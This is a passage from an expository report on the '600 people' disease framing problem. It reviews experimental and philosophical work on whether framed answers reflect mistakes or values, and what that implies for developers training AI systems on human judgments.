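The same researchers found similar attitudes in two experiments that each described one thing in two ways. In one, just over half of participants thought it was in a patient's interest to be influenced by whether a doctor said that a treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. In the other, 45% rated ground beef differently when it was described as "85% lean" than when it was described as "15% fat". When they saw the two descriptions together, 15% of participants changed their ratings, mostly to make them match. Only another 2% did so after reading arguments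 on both sides. These experiments are weaker evidence about the case of the 600 people, because a doctor's or a seller's choice of words can carry information.

People who change their answers are also the most likely to find the change reasonable. They may have changed their answers because they think the wording should matter, or they may be defending what they have just done. To tell which, an experimenter has to find out what people think of a principle before they break it.

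### What people do when they see the conflict

Nielsen and Rehbeck did this with money. Their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first considered general rules of choice, illustrated with coloured circles that stood for unknown gambles. One rule was transitivity. Another was the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires anyone who picks A from A, B and C to pick A when only A and B are on offer. For each rule, participants decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to choose for themselves, knowing that the decision could determine their payment. They then made 33 choices between gambles selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, they saw each rule they had adopted on the same screen as the choices that broke it, and could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

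About 85% of participants wanted the rules to choose for them, while only about 10% wanted the opposite rules to do so. But people who had selected a rule were no better at following it. They broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had not selected it, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants saw where their choices conflicted with a rule they had selected, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and dropped the rule in 13%. In another 37% they changed neither, knowingly breaking a rule they still said they wanted to follow.

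Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) used a similar procedure in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement and showed them the same investments in several formats. For instance, a two-stage gamble appeared both as a sequence of chances and as a single list of final outcomes with their probabilities. When a student's answers differed between formats, the experimenters showed the student both and asked whether it made sense to choose the same or differently. The student could then change either answer, both or neither.

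Among the 237 students who returned two to four weeks later, inconsistent answers fell from 22.4% of possible cases to 8.4%. Students revised 46.0% of inconsistent pairs but only 1.9% of the matching pairs included as a placebo, so a prompt alone does not make people change their answers. The placebo cannot rule out that students made revisions to look consistent, since that motive would give them no reason to change a matching pair. Some revisions must also be corrections of ordinary slips, which people make even when the question stays the same.

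One exception in these results matters more for the disease problem than the average does, because it is the inconsistency most like the framing effect. Students sometimes chose differently when the screen also showed, in grey, events that could have happened but had not. This was the only inconsistency that repeated chances to reconsider did not reduce. Benjamin and colleagues connect it with a reference point set by what might have been, and the two wordings of the disease problem also work by shifting a reference point. The two cases differ, though, because the greyed-out events tell the student something about how the situation arose, while "400 will die" adds nothing to "200 will be saved" for a reader who knows that 600 are at risk.

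Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) only partly confirmed Nielsen and Rehbeck's findings when they reanalysed the original data in *Reconsidering mistakes*. For each rule, they tested whether people who had broken a rule they wanted to follow changed their choices more often than people who had selected and broken its opposite. The difference was clear for only two of the six rules, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. For some of the others, there are too few data to tell. For example, only 5% of participants had selected the opposite of the rule that one should make the same choice each time, which left almost nobody for comparison.

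Bayle and colleagues then tested the independence of irrelevant alternatives on 451 new participants online. Participants who had selected the rule and broken it revised 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for the opposite rule. The difference is statistically solid, but the original laboratory figures were 71% and 17%. A more troubling result is that 78% of the new participants selected the rule and 51% selected its opposite, so some must have endorsed both. Endorsing an abstract rule is therefore weak evidence that someone holds it as a principle, at least in online samples like those developers often use.

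How experimenters present a principle also seems to affect whether people revise choices that conflict with it. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people kept violating the independence axiom of expected utility theory after reading arguments for it, and Humphrey and Kruse reported the same in 2024 and 2025. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts Humphrey and Kruse's direct confrontation with Nielsen and Rehbeck's method of first asking people to endorse the principle in the abstract. People who have already endorsed a rule contradict themselves if they keep a conflicting choice, while people who have only heard an argument for the rule can dismiss the argument.

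This helps to explain why the revision experiments seem to support consistency more than the disease experiment of McKenzie and colleagues, whose participants had not endorsed any principle and read an argument on each side. The principles also differ, since none of Nielsen and Rehbeck's six rules is description invariance. Participants in the revision experiments were also choosing money for themselves, so they had little reason to think that two formats raised different moral considerations.

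The experiments also differ in whether they measured revised answers or judgments of reasonableness. Changing an answer is easy, and a person may do it just to be consistent, without thinking the original unreasonable. For the disease problem, McKenzie and colleagues report how reasonable people found a changed answer, but not which answer they would have given up, so a developer still doesn't know which answer to use as the label. A revised answer provides that label. Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic shift towards or away from risk after reconsideration, though their estimates were noisy, so a developer should not assume that people will choose the gamble more often after reflection.

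### Whether more thought or a different procedure removes the effect

If people change their answers because they read hastily, making them think harder should make their answers more consistent. The simplest way to do this is to show everyone both wordings, but many participants in studies by Frisch and by McKenzie and colleagues still answered the two differently. Asking for reasons does not remove the effect either, since participants in a study by Wall and colleagues still showed it after writing down their thoughts.

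In 2015, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman tested whether training in moral reasoning reduces framing effects. They used a version of the disease problem and trolley problems, which ask whether one may sacrifice one person to save several. Professional philosophers were as susceptible to wording and to the order of the cases as other academics were. The effects were no smaller among those who already knew about framing effects, reported a settled opinion, or claimed expertise on the issues. Making participants wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not help either. Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later compared expert ethicists with laypeople on five biases and found a slight advantage for the experts on some of them. Training may therefore help a little, but a developer could not rely on it to produce answers free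 of framing effects.

Expertise protects against framing better when it supplies a missing fact. McKenzie and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people rated a basketball player who had either "made 40% of shots" or "missed 60%". The wording had much less influence on people who knew basketball, presumably because they already knew what a typical player achieves. On a medical question, the same people were as susceptible as everyone else. Philosophers have no comparable advantage in the problem about 600 people, because it already gives them all the numbers.

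Another procedure is to ask the question in a foreign language. Boaz Keysar, Sayuri Hayakawa and Sun Gyu An reported in 2012 that the framing effect disappeared when people read problems like this one in a language they had learned later in life. Results since then have been mixed and seem to depend on the languages involved. Even a reliable effect would be hard to interpret. A foreign language may help people judge more calmly by creating emotional distance, but it may also weaken their sense of what 400 deaths would mean, or make the difference between the two wordings harder to notice. In the last two cases, the answers would agree because people had responded to less of the question.

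This difficulty affects every kind of debiasing. When a procedure makes the two answers agree, it shows that the disagreement depended on the conditions under which the question was asked. We can conclude that the original answers were mistaken only if we also have a reason to trust the new conditions more. Respondents could provide that reason by rereading the problem in their own language and saying which of their answers they stand by. If the answers still differ after debiasing, that doesn't show whether the difference is a mistake either. The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Cushman studied may have kept changing their answers because they saw a real moral difference between the cases, or because framing resembles an illusion that careful people also see.

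### The same patterns where there is a right answer

Economists have tried to avoid asking people what they endorse by building a task that resembles the disputed one but has a correct answer, and seeing whether people go wrong in the same way.

Oprea (2024), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, asked people to put a dollar value on sets of 100 boxes. In one set, 90 boxes contained $25 and 10 were empty. Under one payment rule, people received the contents of one box opened at random, a lottery with a 90% chance of $25. Under another, which Oprea calls a mirror, they received the average of all the boxes, $22.50 for certain. A person's attitude to risk can justify valuing the lottery at more or less than $22.50, but the mirror is worth exactly $22.50.

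People still misvalued mirrors much as they did lotteries. They undervalued sets in which most boxes held a gain and overvalued sets in which few did, and they did the opposite with losses. They also behaved as if they were averse to losses when they could not lose anything. Those whose valuations of lotteries were furthest from the average value tended to be furthest from it with mirrors too. Oprea concludes that these patterns, which prospect theory was designed to describe, are largely mistakes people make when a value is hard to work out, and that welfare analysis should not treat them as preferences.

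If this is right, it undermines only part of the case for respecting framed answers. Loss aversion and probability weighting do not cause the reversal in the disease problem. Oprea's most relevant finding is that apparent attitudes to risk flipped between gains and losses even when there was no risk. But the participants faced actual gains and losses of money, whereas the two wordings of the disease problem describe the same outcomes.

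The finding is also in dispute. *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* (Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues, 2025) reanalyses the data and attributes the similarity between lotteries and mirrors to a confusing design. The three quarters of participants who made at least one error on the comprehension questions drove the result. They chose options that were worse in every respect 5 to 10 times as often as participants in earlier studies. Oprea (2025) answers in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)* that the remaining quarter's median valuations of mirrors don't show the pattern, but their average valuations do. So a minority of careful participants may have made large errors while the typical one made none, which is a much weaker result than the original.

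### Three methods with conflicting verdicts

Bernheim and colleagues tested this kind of comparison and two other ways of detecting mistakes in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. The 999 participants in the main experiment chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. The sure amount was always $1 more or $1 less than the gamble's average payout, for instance $14 or $16 against a 50% chance of $30. Someone who cared only about the average payout would take the sure amount half of the time. Participants took it about three quarters of the time, and the researchers wanted to know whether this caution was a mistake.

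One method is to check for misunderstanding. Participants filled in a table of every possible payment and its probability for each option, and the researchers set aside choices where the table was wrong. A second method uses confidence. Participants rated how confident they felt about each choice from 0 to 100, and the researchers treated choices rated below 50 as suspect. The last method, Oprea's, is pattern matching. Participants also chose between sure amounts, one of which was written as a formula such as 0.5 × $30, and the researchers checked whether they showed the same preference for the simpler option.

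| Method | Result | Verdict | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstanding | Sure amount chosen in 75% of cases with a correct table, 67% with an incorrect one | Caution is not a mistake | Misses errors that the table does not ask about |
| Low confidence | Sure amount chosen in 78% of confident choices, 43% of the others | Taking the risk is the likelier mistake | People also report low confidence because the outcome is uncertain |
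| Pattern matching | "Sure" option chosen in 76% of risky tasks and 64% of riskless ones | Caution is a mistake | People may think that the riskless task involves risk |

The methods disagreed in the same way about the common ratio effect, in which people become more willing to take the riskier option when both options' chances of paying out shrink by the same factor. A researcher who used only one method would have reached a confident conclusion that depended on the method chosen.

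Tables of outcomes worked well for detecting the errors they were designed to detect. In the riskless tasks, where one option was plainly better, people with correct tables chose the better option 97% of the time, and people with incorrect tables only 65%. But about a quarter of the wrong choices came from people whose tables were correct. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that some of these people did not trust their own arithmetic and avoided the option that needed it. The gamble in the disease problem is also harder to evaluate than the sure option, so the same distrust could make respondents too cautious. But it would do so under both wordings, so it would not explain why they change their answers.

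Participants who completed the table before each choice chose wrongly in 11% of riskless tasks, while those who completed it after making all their choices did so in 24%. In the risky tasks, the share taking the sure amount was almost the same in the two groups, at 74% and 76%. Completing the table first therefore more than halved the rate of clear errors but hardly changed caution, which suggests that most of the caution had a different source from those errors.

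Low confidence is a poor guide to whether a choice is a mistake, because people mean different things by it. In a follow-up with 600 new participants, Bernheim and colleagues explained eight possible reasons for lacking confidence and asked people to rate how far each applied to their own choices. Four of the reasons, such as misreading the options or using an unreliable shortcut, imply that the choice could be better. The other four do not imply this, and they include finding the options almost equally good and knowing that a gamble may turn out badly. People often gave reasons from this second group, and those who had chosen the gamble were especially likely to mention its risk.

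Discarding low-confidence answers could badly distort the training data in the disease problem. Suppose that 30% of the people who choose the gamble report low confidence, because they know that everyone will probably die, but only 10% of those who choose the sure option do. If a developer removes the low-confidence answers from the 1981 results, the share choosing the sure option rises from 72% to 77% under the saved wording and from 22% to 27% under the die wording. In an equal mix of both wordings, it rises from 47% to 53%. The reward model would then score the sure option higher instead of the gamble, though nobody had shown that any of the discarded answers were mistakes.

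Pattern matching has the same confound as Oprea's experiment. A person who reads "0.5 × $30" as a 50% chance of $30 will treat the riskless task as a gamble, so the two patterns will match even if their attitude to risk is sensible. Bernheim and colleagues reduced this confusion by stressing that the riskless tasks involved no risk, and separately by considering only choices that participants had described correctly. In both cases, caution remained strong in the risky tasks but shrank sharply in the riskless ones. The researchers attribute the remaining match to causes that do not imply the risky choices could be improved.

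Together, their results favour the narrowest method. They use all such tests only to exclude answers, never to prove that the remaining answers are sound, and so regard excluding a sound answer as worse than missing a mistake. That priority also suits a developer, because a later test can still catch a mistake left in the data, but the system won't learn a value that a filter has removed.

### From money to other people's lives

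Checks of understanding transfer most easily. A developer can ask respondents how many people live and die under each programme, and with what probability. The answers are right or wrong whatever the respondent values. It is better to ask after the choice, because filling in both numbers beforehand would give people the complete description. That by itself removes more than half of the usual framing effect, and the developer would no longer be measuring responses to the original text.

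Confidence is a poor guide to whether a changed answer about lives is a mistake. Someone deciding whether 400 strangers die may feel unsure because the decision is morally hard, and someone who feels no doubt has not necessarily thought about it better. To check whether the changed answers follow the same pattern as mistakes, the developer would need a version of the problem with a right answer. The developer could offer one programme that saves 190 of 600 people and another that saves exactly one third of them, then describe the same programmes by their deaths, as 410 people and exactly two thirds of the 600. Since a third of 600 is 200, anyone who wants more survivors should choose the second programme both times. If people tended to choose the first programme under the saved wording and the second under the die wording, difficulty with numbers could explain part of the ordinary framing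 effect. The developer would have to check that people had not read "one third" as a one-in-three chance.

Asking people to reconsider their answers is the test most worth adapting, but it also has the largest gaps. In the experiments of Nielsen and Rehbeck and of Benjamin and colleagues, people reconsidered what they wanted for themselves. Neither experiment shows whether someone would revise a decision about strangers' lives, which programme they would settle on, or whether they would still prefer it as an official who must answer to the people affected. The disease problem also has much higher stakes than a small gamble. It is easy to understand why someone would refuse a two-thirds chance that 600 people die, even though refusing a favourable $1 bet would look odd in a person with ordinary savings.

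A developer could fill some of these gaps with the 1,000 respondents from the earlier example, of whom 160 switched from the sure option to the gamble when the wording changed from "saved" to "die", and 60 switched the other way. After the last session, everyone who switched sees both of their answers, in random order, and may change either, both or neither. Some people whose answers already matched also see theirs, as a placebo. Suppose 45 of the 60 make their answers agree. The wording is unlikely to have caused these 60 switches, so this suggests people correct about three quarters of ordinary slips. If 60 of the 160 switches are also slips, about 45 of those 60 people will make their answers agree. If 95 of the 160 do so in total, the other 50 would come from the 100 people whom the wording influenced.

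Half of the framing effect would then be a mistake by the respondents' own standard, and the developer would know which programme each of them chose on reflection. Another 65 people would have kept both answers after reviewing them. Some may be defending what they said, and others may have found that each wording raised something they care about. Asking them to reconsider again would not separate the two groups.

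## Testing whether a changed answer expresses a value

In the earlier example, 65 people chose the sure option under the saved wording and the gamble under the die wording, and kept both answers after seeing them side by side. To defend both answers, they need a value that favours a different programme under each wording or leaves both programmes acceptable. The value must also fit the facts. Someone who gambles because "400 people will die" sounds like killing may be genuinely averse to killing, but misapplies that aversion if the programme kills nobody.

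### Causing deaths and failing to prevent them

Many people think it is worse to drown someone than to walk past someone who is already drowning. The philosophers Philippa Foot and Warren Quinn studied this distinction between doing and allowing harm through pairs of cases. In the first case of one pair, a rescuer can save either five people from the tide or one person elsewhere, and it is permissible to save the five. In the second, the rescuer can reach the five only by driving over someone trapped on the road, which Quinn judged to be wrong. Five people live and one dies in both cases, so the moral difference seems to lie in how the one person dies.

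Tamara Horowitz argued in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998) that prospect theory can explain these judgments without a moral principle. Leaving the person in danger elsewhere counts as a missed gain because they were already likely to die, while running over the person on the road counts as a loss, which feels worse, because they were safe. Horowitz used the disease problem to show that reference points affect choices about lives. *Impact of Psychological Research on Moral Theory* (Dreisbach, 2012) reports her conclusion that Quinn was not making a moral judgment at all. If she is right, a respondent who gambles to avoid "causing" 400 deaths is only describing the effect of a reference point in moral terms.

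However, prospect theory doesn't fully reproduce Quinn's judgment. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, saving five people is worth 5^0.88 ≈ 4.1 and killing one counts as a loss of 2.25, so the theory still favors driving over the person. Dreisbach's reconstruction of Horowitz's own calculation ranks the options the same way. Loss aversion makes the case for saving the five weaker than in the seaside case, but it doesn't make the killing wrong unless a loss counts more than 4.1 times as much as a gain. *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* (1999) also objects that Horowitz misconstrues how reflection on intuitive judgments works in moral thinking. Discovering what caused someone's first reaction does not settle whether they should endorse it after thinking it over.

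Frances Kamm defended the moral distinction in *Moral intuitions, cognitive psychology, and the harming-versus-not-aiding distinction* (1998) and again in a 2007 book. *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses* (Colombo, 2018) summarises her argument. Gains and losses describe where people end up relative to a starting point, whereas doing and allowing describe what an agent contributed to the result. An official can therefore fail to prevent a loss without imposing it. The saved wording makes the 400 deaths look like gains that the official denies people, and the die wording like losses that the official fails to prevent. Failing to prevent a loss may seem worse than denying a gain, but the disease kills the people in both cases. Kamm concludes that people who think carefully will see this and stop changing their answers.

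In her reply, she defends the moral distinction but attributes the changed answer to misleading wording. Her prediction about careful thought also has little support so far. The philosophers in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's study were still susceptible to framing, although nobody told them explicitly who or what would cause the deaths.

Colombo agrees with Kamm that the distinction between doing and allowing harm differs from the distinction between losses and missed gains, but she thinks that wording affects how people classify an action. Under the "saved" wording, the sure option looks like saving 200 people while allowing 400 to die. The "die" wording sets a different reference point, so the same option looks like causing 400 deaths. Colombo suggests that people switch programmes because they take risks to avoid doing harm but avoid risks when they would be allowing it.

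She also objects that Kamm can classify both programmes as allowing harm only because Kamm already defines doing harm as intruding on someone's body or possessions. If philosophers are supposed to build such definitions from intuitions about cases, they cannot use a definition to dismiss those intuitions. Colombo thinks the disease problem is a borderline case with no obvious answer, so people compare it with clearer cases, and a word like "die" influences which ones come to mind. She does not conclude that moral intuitions are unreliable in general.

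Her account explains the switch without justifying it. If the programme fails to save 400 people rather than killing them, a respondent who gambles to avoid killing them has misclassified it. A developer who trains on that answer teaches the AI system this mistake along with the value. The account also covers less than prospect theory, because people show the same reversal when choosing between gambles with their own money, where they cannot harm anyone else.

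### Whether respondents think the programme kills

In a 2017 paper, Sandra Dreisbach and Daniel Guevara defended the common answers. They suggested that the die wording may imply "something lethal about the intervention itself" (quoted in Żuradzki, *Rational framing effects and morally valid reasons*, 2022). Someone who believes this could reasonably refuse to cause 400 deaths for certain and prefer a gamble that might harm nobody. Under the saved wording, the same person could reasonably prefer a certain rescue to a gamble that will probably save nobody. This defence is non-consequentialist, because it evaluates actions by more than their results. If it is right, the respondents were judging two different programmes, and a developer should write a clearer question. Keeping both answers would attach them to a description that doesn't specify which programme the respondent had in mind.

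The original text says only that the programmes "combat the disease", which leaves room for such readings. In her 2012 dissertation, Dreisbach describes how respondents might fill in the details. The "saved" wording may suggest healthy people who need protection. The sure option could then be a proven vaccine in short supply, and the gamble an untested vaccine for everyone, which endangers 200 people the proven one would have protected. The "die" wording may suggest people who are already infected. The sure option could then be a treatment that works only for some, and the gamble an experimental one that gives everybody a chance.

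These stories lead to the usual choices, but Dreisbach has no evidence that respondents imagined them. The reasons work just as well in the other story, since an experimental treatment endangers the 200 patients whom the established one would have cured, and an untested vaccine gives everybody a chance. So the missing details could explain the switch only if respondents also noticed different reasons in the two stories.

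In *Harms, Benefits, and Framing Effects* (2017), the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argued that changing the die wording to "400 will die of the disease" would rule out the lethal reading. He expected people to prefer the gamble anyway, which would mean that an aversion to killing doesn't explain the switch. A commenter replied that people naturally read "if A is done, B will happen" as saying that A causes B, so the new wording could still mean that adopting the programme causes 400 people to die of the disease. A further revision came out of the discussion, saying that if the programme goes ahead, 400 people will still die of the disease. The commenter thought this would probably remove the causal reading.

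Nobody in the exchange tested the revision, and the result would be hard to interpret. The word "still" implies that the deaths would happen anyway. This removes the suggestion of killing but also moves the reference point towards 600 deaths, so either change could explain a smaller framing effect.

Żuradzki also defends the common answers on moral grounds, but his data give little support to the lethal reading. He and two colleagues asked participants who had seen all four descriptions to rate each programme on a seven-point scale. They found no significant differences in how strongly people agreed that a programme "will harm many people" or "will kill many people". In another study, people chose a programme in the standard problem and then marked up to three reasons. About 20% to 30% of those who chose each programme marked that it seemed less harmful, again with no significant difference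 between programmes. If people gambled under the die wording to avoid killing, they should have marked this reason more often than other participants did. The ratings are weaker evidence than the reasons, because participants who had seen all four descriptions may have noticed that there were only two programmes. A minority may also have thought one programme was lethal without this showing in the average ratings.

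In a study of 164 people, participants rated the gamble under the saved wording as fairer than the sure option under either wording. Żuradzki's explanation is that the gamble treats everyone alike, since all 600 live or all 600 die, while the sure option always leaves some alive and others dead. But a concern for this kind of fairness favours the gamble under both wordings, so it cannot by itself explain why people switch. Participants also rated the gamble as fairer under the saved wording than under the die wording, so judgments of fairness seem to depend on framing too.

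DeKay's experiment is further evidence that people will gamble even when they don't imagine killing anyone. Most participants took the risk when the sure option mentioned only the people who would not be saved, and failing to save someone is a standard example of allowing harm rather than doing harm.

### How much extra weight caused deaths would need

Suppose that a respondent does read the die wording as killing, and gives each death they cause w times as much weight as a death they allow. The sure option then has a moral cost of 400w. The gamble has a 2/3 chance of causing 600 deaths, so its expected cost is

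2/3 × 600w = 400w

The programmes tie for every value of w. Under the saved wording, where the respondent only allows deaths, both programmes have an expected loss of 400, so they tie again. Even someone who thinks killing is a hundred times worse than letting die has no reason yet to choose different programmes under the two wordings.

That person does have a reason to reject both programmes under the die wording. Doing nothing allows 600 deaths, which have a total weight of 600, and this is less than 400w whenever w is above 1.5. The disease problem doesn't include the option of doing nothing, but we might expect a respondent who believed that both programmes killed people to ask for it.

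Żuradzki suggests that people may prefer to let chance decide the fate of the 600. If deaths in the gamble then count as allowed, the harm counted against it falls to 400, which breaks the tie. But if a doctor gives 600 people a vaccine with a 2/3 chance of killing them all, and it kills them, the doctor has not merely allowed them to die. A respondent who favours the gamble while admitting that it may kill people needs an additional principle.

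| Additional principle | Cost of the sure option | Expected cost of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Killing for certain has a special cost, C | 400w + C | 400w |
| Killing anyone at all has a fixed cost, F | 400w + F | 400w + 2/3 F |
| Each further death counts for less | 400^0.88 × w ≈ 195w | 2/3 × 600^0.88 × w ≈ 186w |

An extra penalty for certain killing would depend on a small difference in probability. If the sure option became a 99% chance of killing 404 people, the expected number of deaths would hardly change, but the penalty would no longer apply. It is hard to see why the last percentage point should matter so much.

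A fixed penalty for killing anyone is easier to understand, since many people would care about having killed nobody. But acting on it can lead to more deaths. If the penalty F equals the weight of 60 caused deaths, the respondent prefers the gamble until the chance of killing all 600 exceeds (400 + 60)/(600 + 60), or about 70%. At that point the gamble kills 418 people on average, so the respondent accepts 18 more expected deaths for a chance of killing nobody.

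Giving less weight to each further death produces the same curve as prospect theory, and w cancels out just as the loss-aversion factor did. With an exponent of 0.88, the 600th death counts about 41% as much as the first. People may well respond to large numbers this way, but few would defend that weighting to the family of the 600th victim.

Moral theorists have not yet settled which of these principles, if any, to accept. Deontologists hold that people have duties that do not reduce to producing the best results. *Duty and Doubt*, written by a deontologist, concedes that deontologists have offered no systematic account of how to decide under uncertainty. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, proposes one for absolutists, who hold that no amount of benefit can outweigh our strictest duties. An agent assigns a "duty value" to each outcome, rules out actions whose expected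 duty value is too low, and chooses the action with the best expected results from the rest.

This rule can favour the gamble on the lethal reading, but only under a particular view of the duty. If each death caused lowers duty value by the same amount, both programmes have the same expected duty value, and the rule excludes both or neither. If killing instead has a duty value of −1 however many people die, the sure option scores −1 and the gamble −2/3, so a threshold between these numbers excludes only the sure option.

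A full defence must also explain why people choose the sure option under the saved wording. They might place a value S on an outcome in which at least somebody survives. The sure option secures all of S, while the gamble secures a third of it on average, so the sure option leads by 2/3 S. But 200 people survive under the die wording too, so S should count there as well. With the fixed cost of killing included, the gamble's lead under the die wording is

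F/3 − 2S/3

which is positive only if F is more than twice S. A person could consistently hold these values and change programmes. They would have to believe that the programme kills under one wording but not the other, care whether they kill anyone, and care less than half as much whether anyone survives. This is a much more specific moral view than the ordinary belief that killing is worse than letting die, and no experiment has shown that frame-dependent respondents hold it.

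### Whose loss the wording describes

People might instead defend their changed answers by saying that losses matter more than gains. This can be reasonable when the loss is their own. In an example Colombo describes, people demanded more money to give up a healthy knee than to forgo getting back one they had already lost. They had good reason to, because losing a healthy knee disrupts a life in ways that failing to recover one does not.

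Economists face a similar question when they decide whether feelings of gain and loss should count towards a person's welfare. Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, divide a person's motivation into the ordinary benefits of an outcome, u, and a part that depends on how the outcome compares with a reference point, v. In simplified form, they write

welfare = u + πv

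A planner sets π to 1 if they consider v part of a person's real interests and to 0 if they consider it a bias. People's choices alone cannot show which view is right, because people act on u + v in either case. Reck and Seibold therefore treat π as the planner's own moral judgment.

The planner can sometimes choose a policy without making that judgment. Many German workers retire exactly at the normal retirement age, which acts as a reference point. In Reck and Seibold's simplest model of loss aversion, raising that age by a year improves welfare either way. If feelings of loss count, workers benefit because their years of leisure compare better with the new reference point. If the feelings are a bias, workers benefit because they stop retiring too early. But the effect of paying people more to retire later depends strongly on π. In the 2026 version, Reck and Seibold report that "local"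 increases in the retirement age are beneficial and that financial incentives have ambiguous effects.

This result does not apply to the disease problem. Reck and Seibold's model has no uncertainty, and their main results exclude diminishing sensitivity, the flattening of the value curve that produces the reversal. Their worker also bears the consequences of the decision, whereas the person choosing between programmes for the 600 people usually does not.

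The wording changes nothing for the people at risk. If chance determines which 200 survive under the sure option, each of the 600 has a 1/3 chance of living under either programme. Describing deaths as losses doesn't make those who die worse off, and their relatives' grief doesn't depend on which wording a survey respondent saw. An official may feel worse after reading about deaths than about survivors. A planner could count that feeling, but it would be a poor reason to choose a different programme for everyone else, especially since rewording the text would remove the feeling.

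Treating loss aversion as a genuine preference also leads to strange advice. In Reck and Seibold's simplest model, a lower reference point is always better, which would imply setting the retirement age as high as possible. They discuss several reasons to resist that conclusion, including that an extreme age may not be credible. The corresponding advice for the disease would be to tell the public to expect 600 deaths, so that every survivor feels like a gain. This might make the news easier to bear without saving any lives.

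### Values that leave both programmes open

McKenzie and colleagues defend changed answers without having to find a reason for each one. They point out that description invariance assumes complete preferences, meaning that a rational person faced with any two options either prefers one or ranks them exactly equal. A respondent whose values do not rank the two programmes can choose the sure option once and the gamble another time without ever choosing something worse.

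A small improvement to one option breaks an exact tie but may not settle an incomplete preference. As McKenzie and colleagues note, someone who cares only about the expected number of survivors may choose either programme. But that person must choose the sure option if it saves 201 people instead of 200. Someone else may judge only that saving 150 people for certain is worse than the gamble and that saving 250 for certain is better. For that person, saving 201 or even 210 people for certain may not settle the choice.

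Sher and McKenzie, in *Incomplete Preferences and Rational Framing Effects*, distinguish two ways a person's preferences can be incomplete. The person's values may be too imprecise, as when a mug seems worth somewhere between $5 and $10, or the person may have conflicting values and no principle for combining them. Their example of the second is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who was torn between caring for his mother and fighting the Nazis. In the disease problem, a respondent may want both to guarantee some survivors and to keep open a chance that everyone lives. If the "saved" wording brings to mind the guarantee and the "die" wording brings to mind the chance of losing nobody, each answer expresses something the person cares about.

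Incomplete preferences are the most plausible defence of the 65 people who kept both answers, because this explanation doesn't require them to think that a programme is lethal or that 400 deaths become worse when someone mentions them. But it still needs evidence, because the usual experiments don't show whether a respondent has incomplete preferences or a settled preference that one of the wordings obscures. McKenzie and colleagues argue that human values are generally too imprecise to rank every pair of options. Their argument makes incompleteness likely in many hard choices but doesn't show that it explains this one.

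The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez goes further, arguing that rationality sometimes requires people to see a choice through several frames. He discusses Agamemnon, who must sacrifice his daughter Iphigenia before his fleet can sail to Troy. Agamemnon prefers obeying the goddess Artemis to failing his fleet, and failing his fleet to murdering his daughter, yet he knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez argues that such preferences can be rational when a situation is complex enough for each description to highlight a different serious reason.

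Unlike Agamemnon, most respondents to the disease problem see only one description, so they don't compare the two. Bermúdez does not use his account to defend simple risky choices like theirs. He thinks the wording merely triggers an attitude to risk. Żuradzki thinks Bermúdez concedes too much and that people may be responding to moral reasons even in these choices. People who keep both answers after seeing that the descriptions are equivalent are more like Agamemnon, but they would also need to say what each description shows them about the choice.

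Even if the defence from incomplete preferences succeeds, it shows only that both answers are permissible, not that the wording is a reason for either. This matters more for an AI adviser than for a respondent who answers once. Suppose the health ministry has a programme that will certainly save 200 people. An official asks about it in terms of deaths, and the adviser recommends replacing it with the gamble. Before the ministry acts, a colleague asks in terms of lives saved, and the adviser recommends replacing the gamble with another programme that will certainly save 190. If the respondents' values do not rank the gamble against either sure programme, each recommendation is acceptable by itself, but together they leave the ministry with a programme that saves ten fewer people.

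McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that choices that are harmless separately can be faulty in combination. They suggest that people may avoid this by being "coherently arbitrary", or keeping to an arbitrary first choice in later, related decisions. An adviser could do the same if it remembered its earlier recommendation. But then only the first official's wording would affect the result, so it would no longer reproduce the respondents' changing answers.

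There is also no settled rule for what the adviser should do first. Sher and McKenzie point out that the leading formal models of decision-making assume that a person has already combined their values, and so don't explain how to combine them. A developer who learns that respondents care about both guaranteed survivors and a chance of saving everyone has learned something useful about their values, but still doesn't know which option to choose.

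### Questions that separate the explanations

To find out whether people switch because they want to avoid killing, a developer can vary the stated cause of death separately from the wording. Every respondent reads that the disease will kill all 600 people if nobody acts. Half then read that neither programme can harm anyone and that anybody who dies will die of the disease. The other half read that both programmes use a vaccine that stops the disease completely, but the vaccine will kill anybody who dies. Within each half, the developer randomly assigns the saved or the die wording and describes the sure option completely in both.

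The table shows what the main explanations predict for the share choosing the sure option. It starts from the 75% and 65% in DeKay's experiment with complete descriptions.

| Explanation of the switch | Disease kills: saved, die | Vaccine kills: saved, die |
|---|---|---|
| The die wording suggests killing | 75%, 75% | 65%, 65% |
| The wording changes the reference point | 75%, 65% | 75%, 65% |
| Both contribute equally | 75%, 70% | 70%, 65% |

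Each of the four groups would again need about 330 people to detect a 10-point difference between wordings. If answers depend on the stated cause and not the wording, the original switch probably reflected a real moral concern combined with an unclear question. If they depend only on the wording, the distinction between doing and allowing harm does not explain the switch. Answers might also depend on both. For example, the two wordings might produce 75% and 65% when the disease kills, but 65% and 55% when the vaccine does. Respondents would then care about causing deaths, but the wording would still shift answers by the same 10 points for some other reason. Evidence that people hold a value therefore does not establish that it produced the framing effect.

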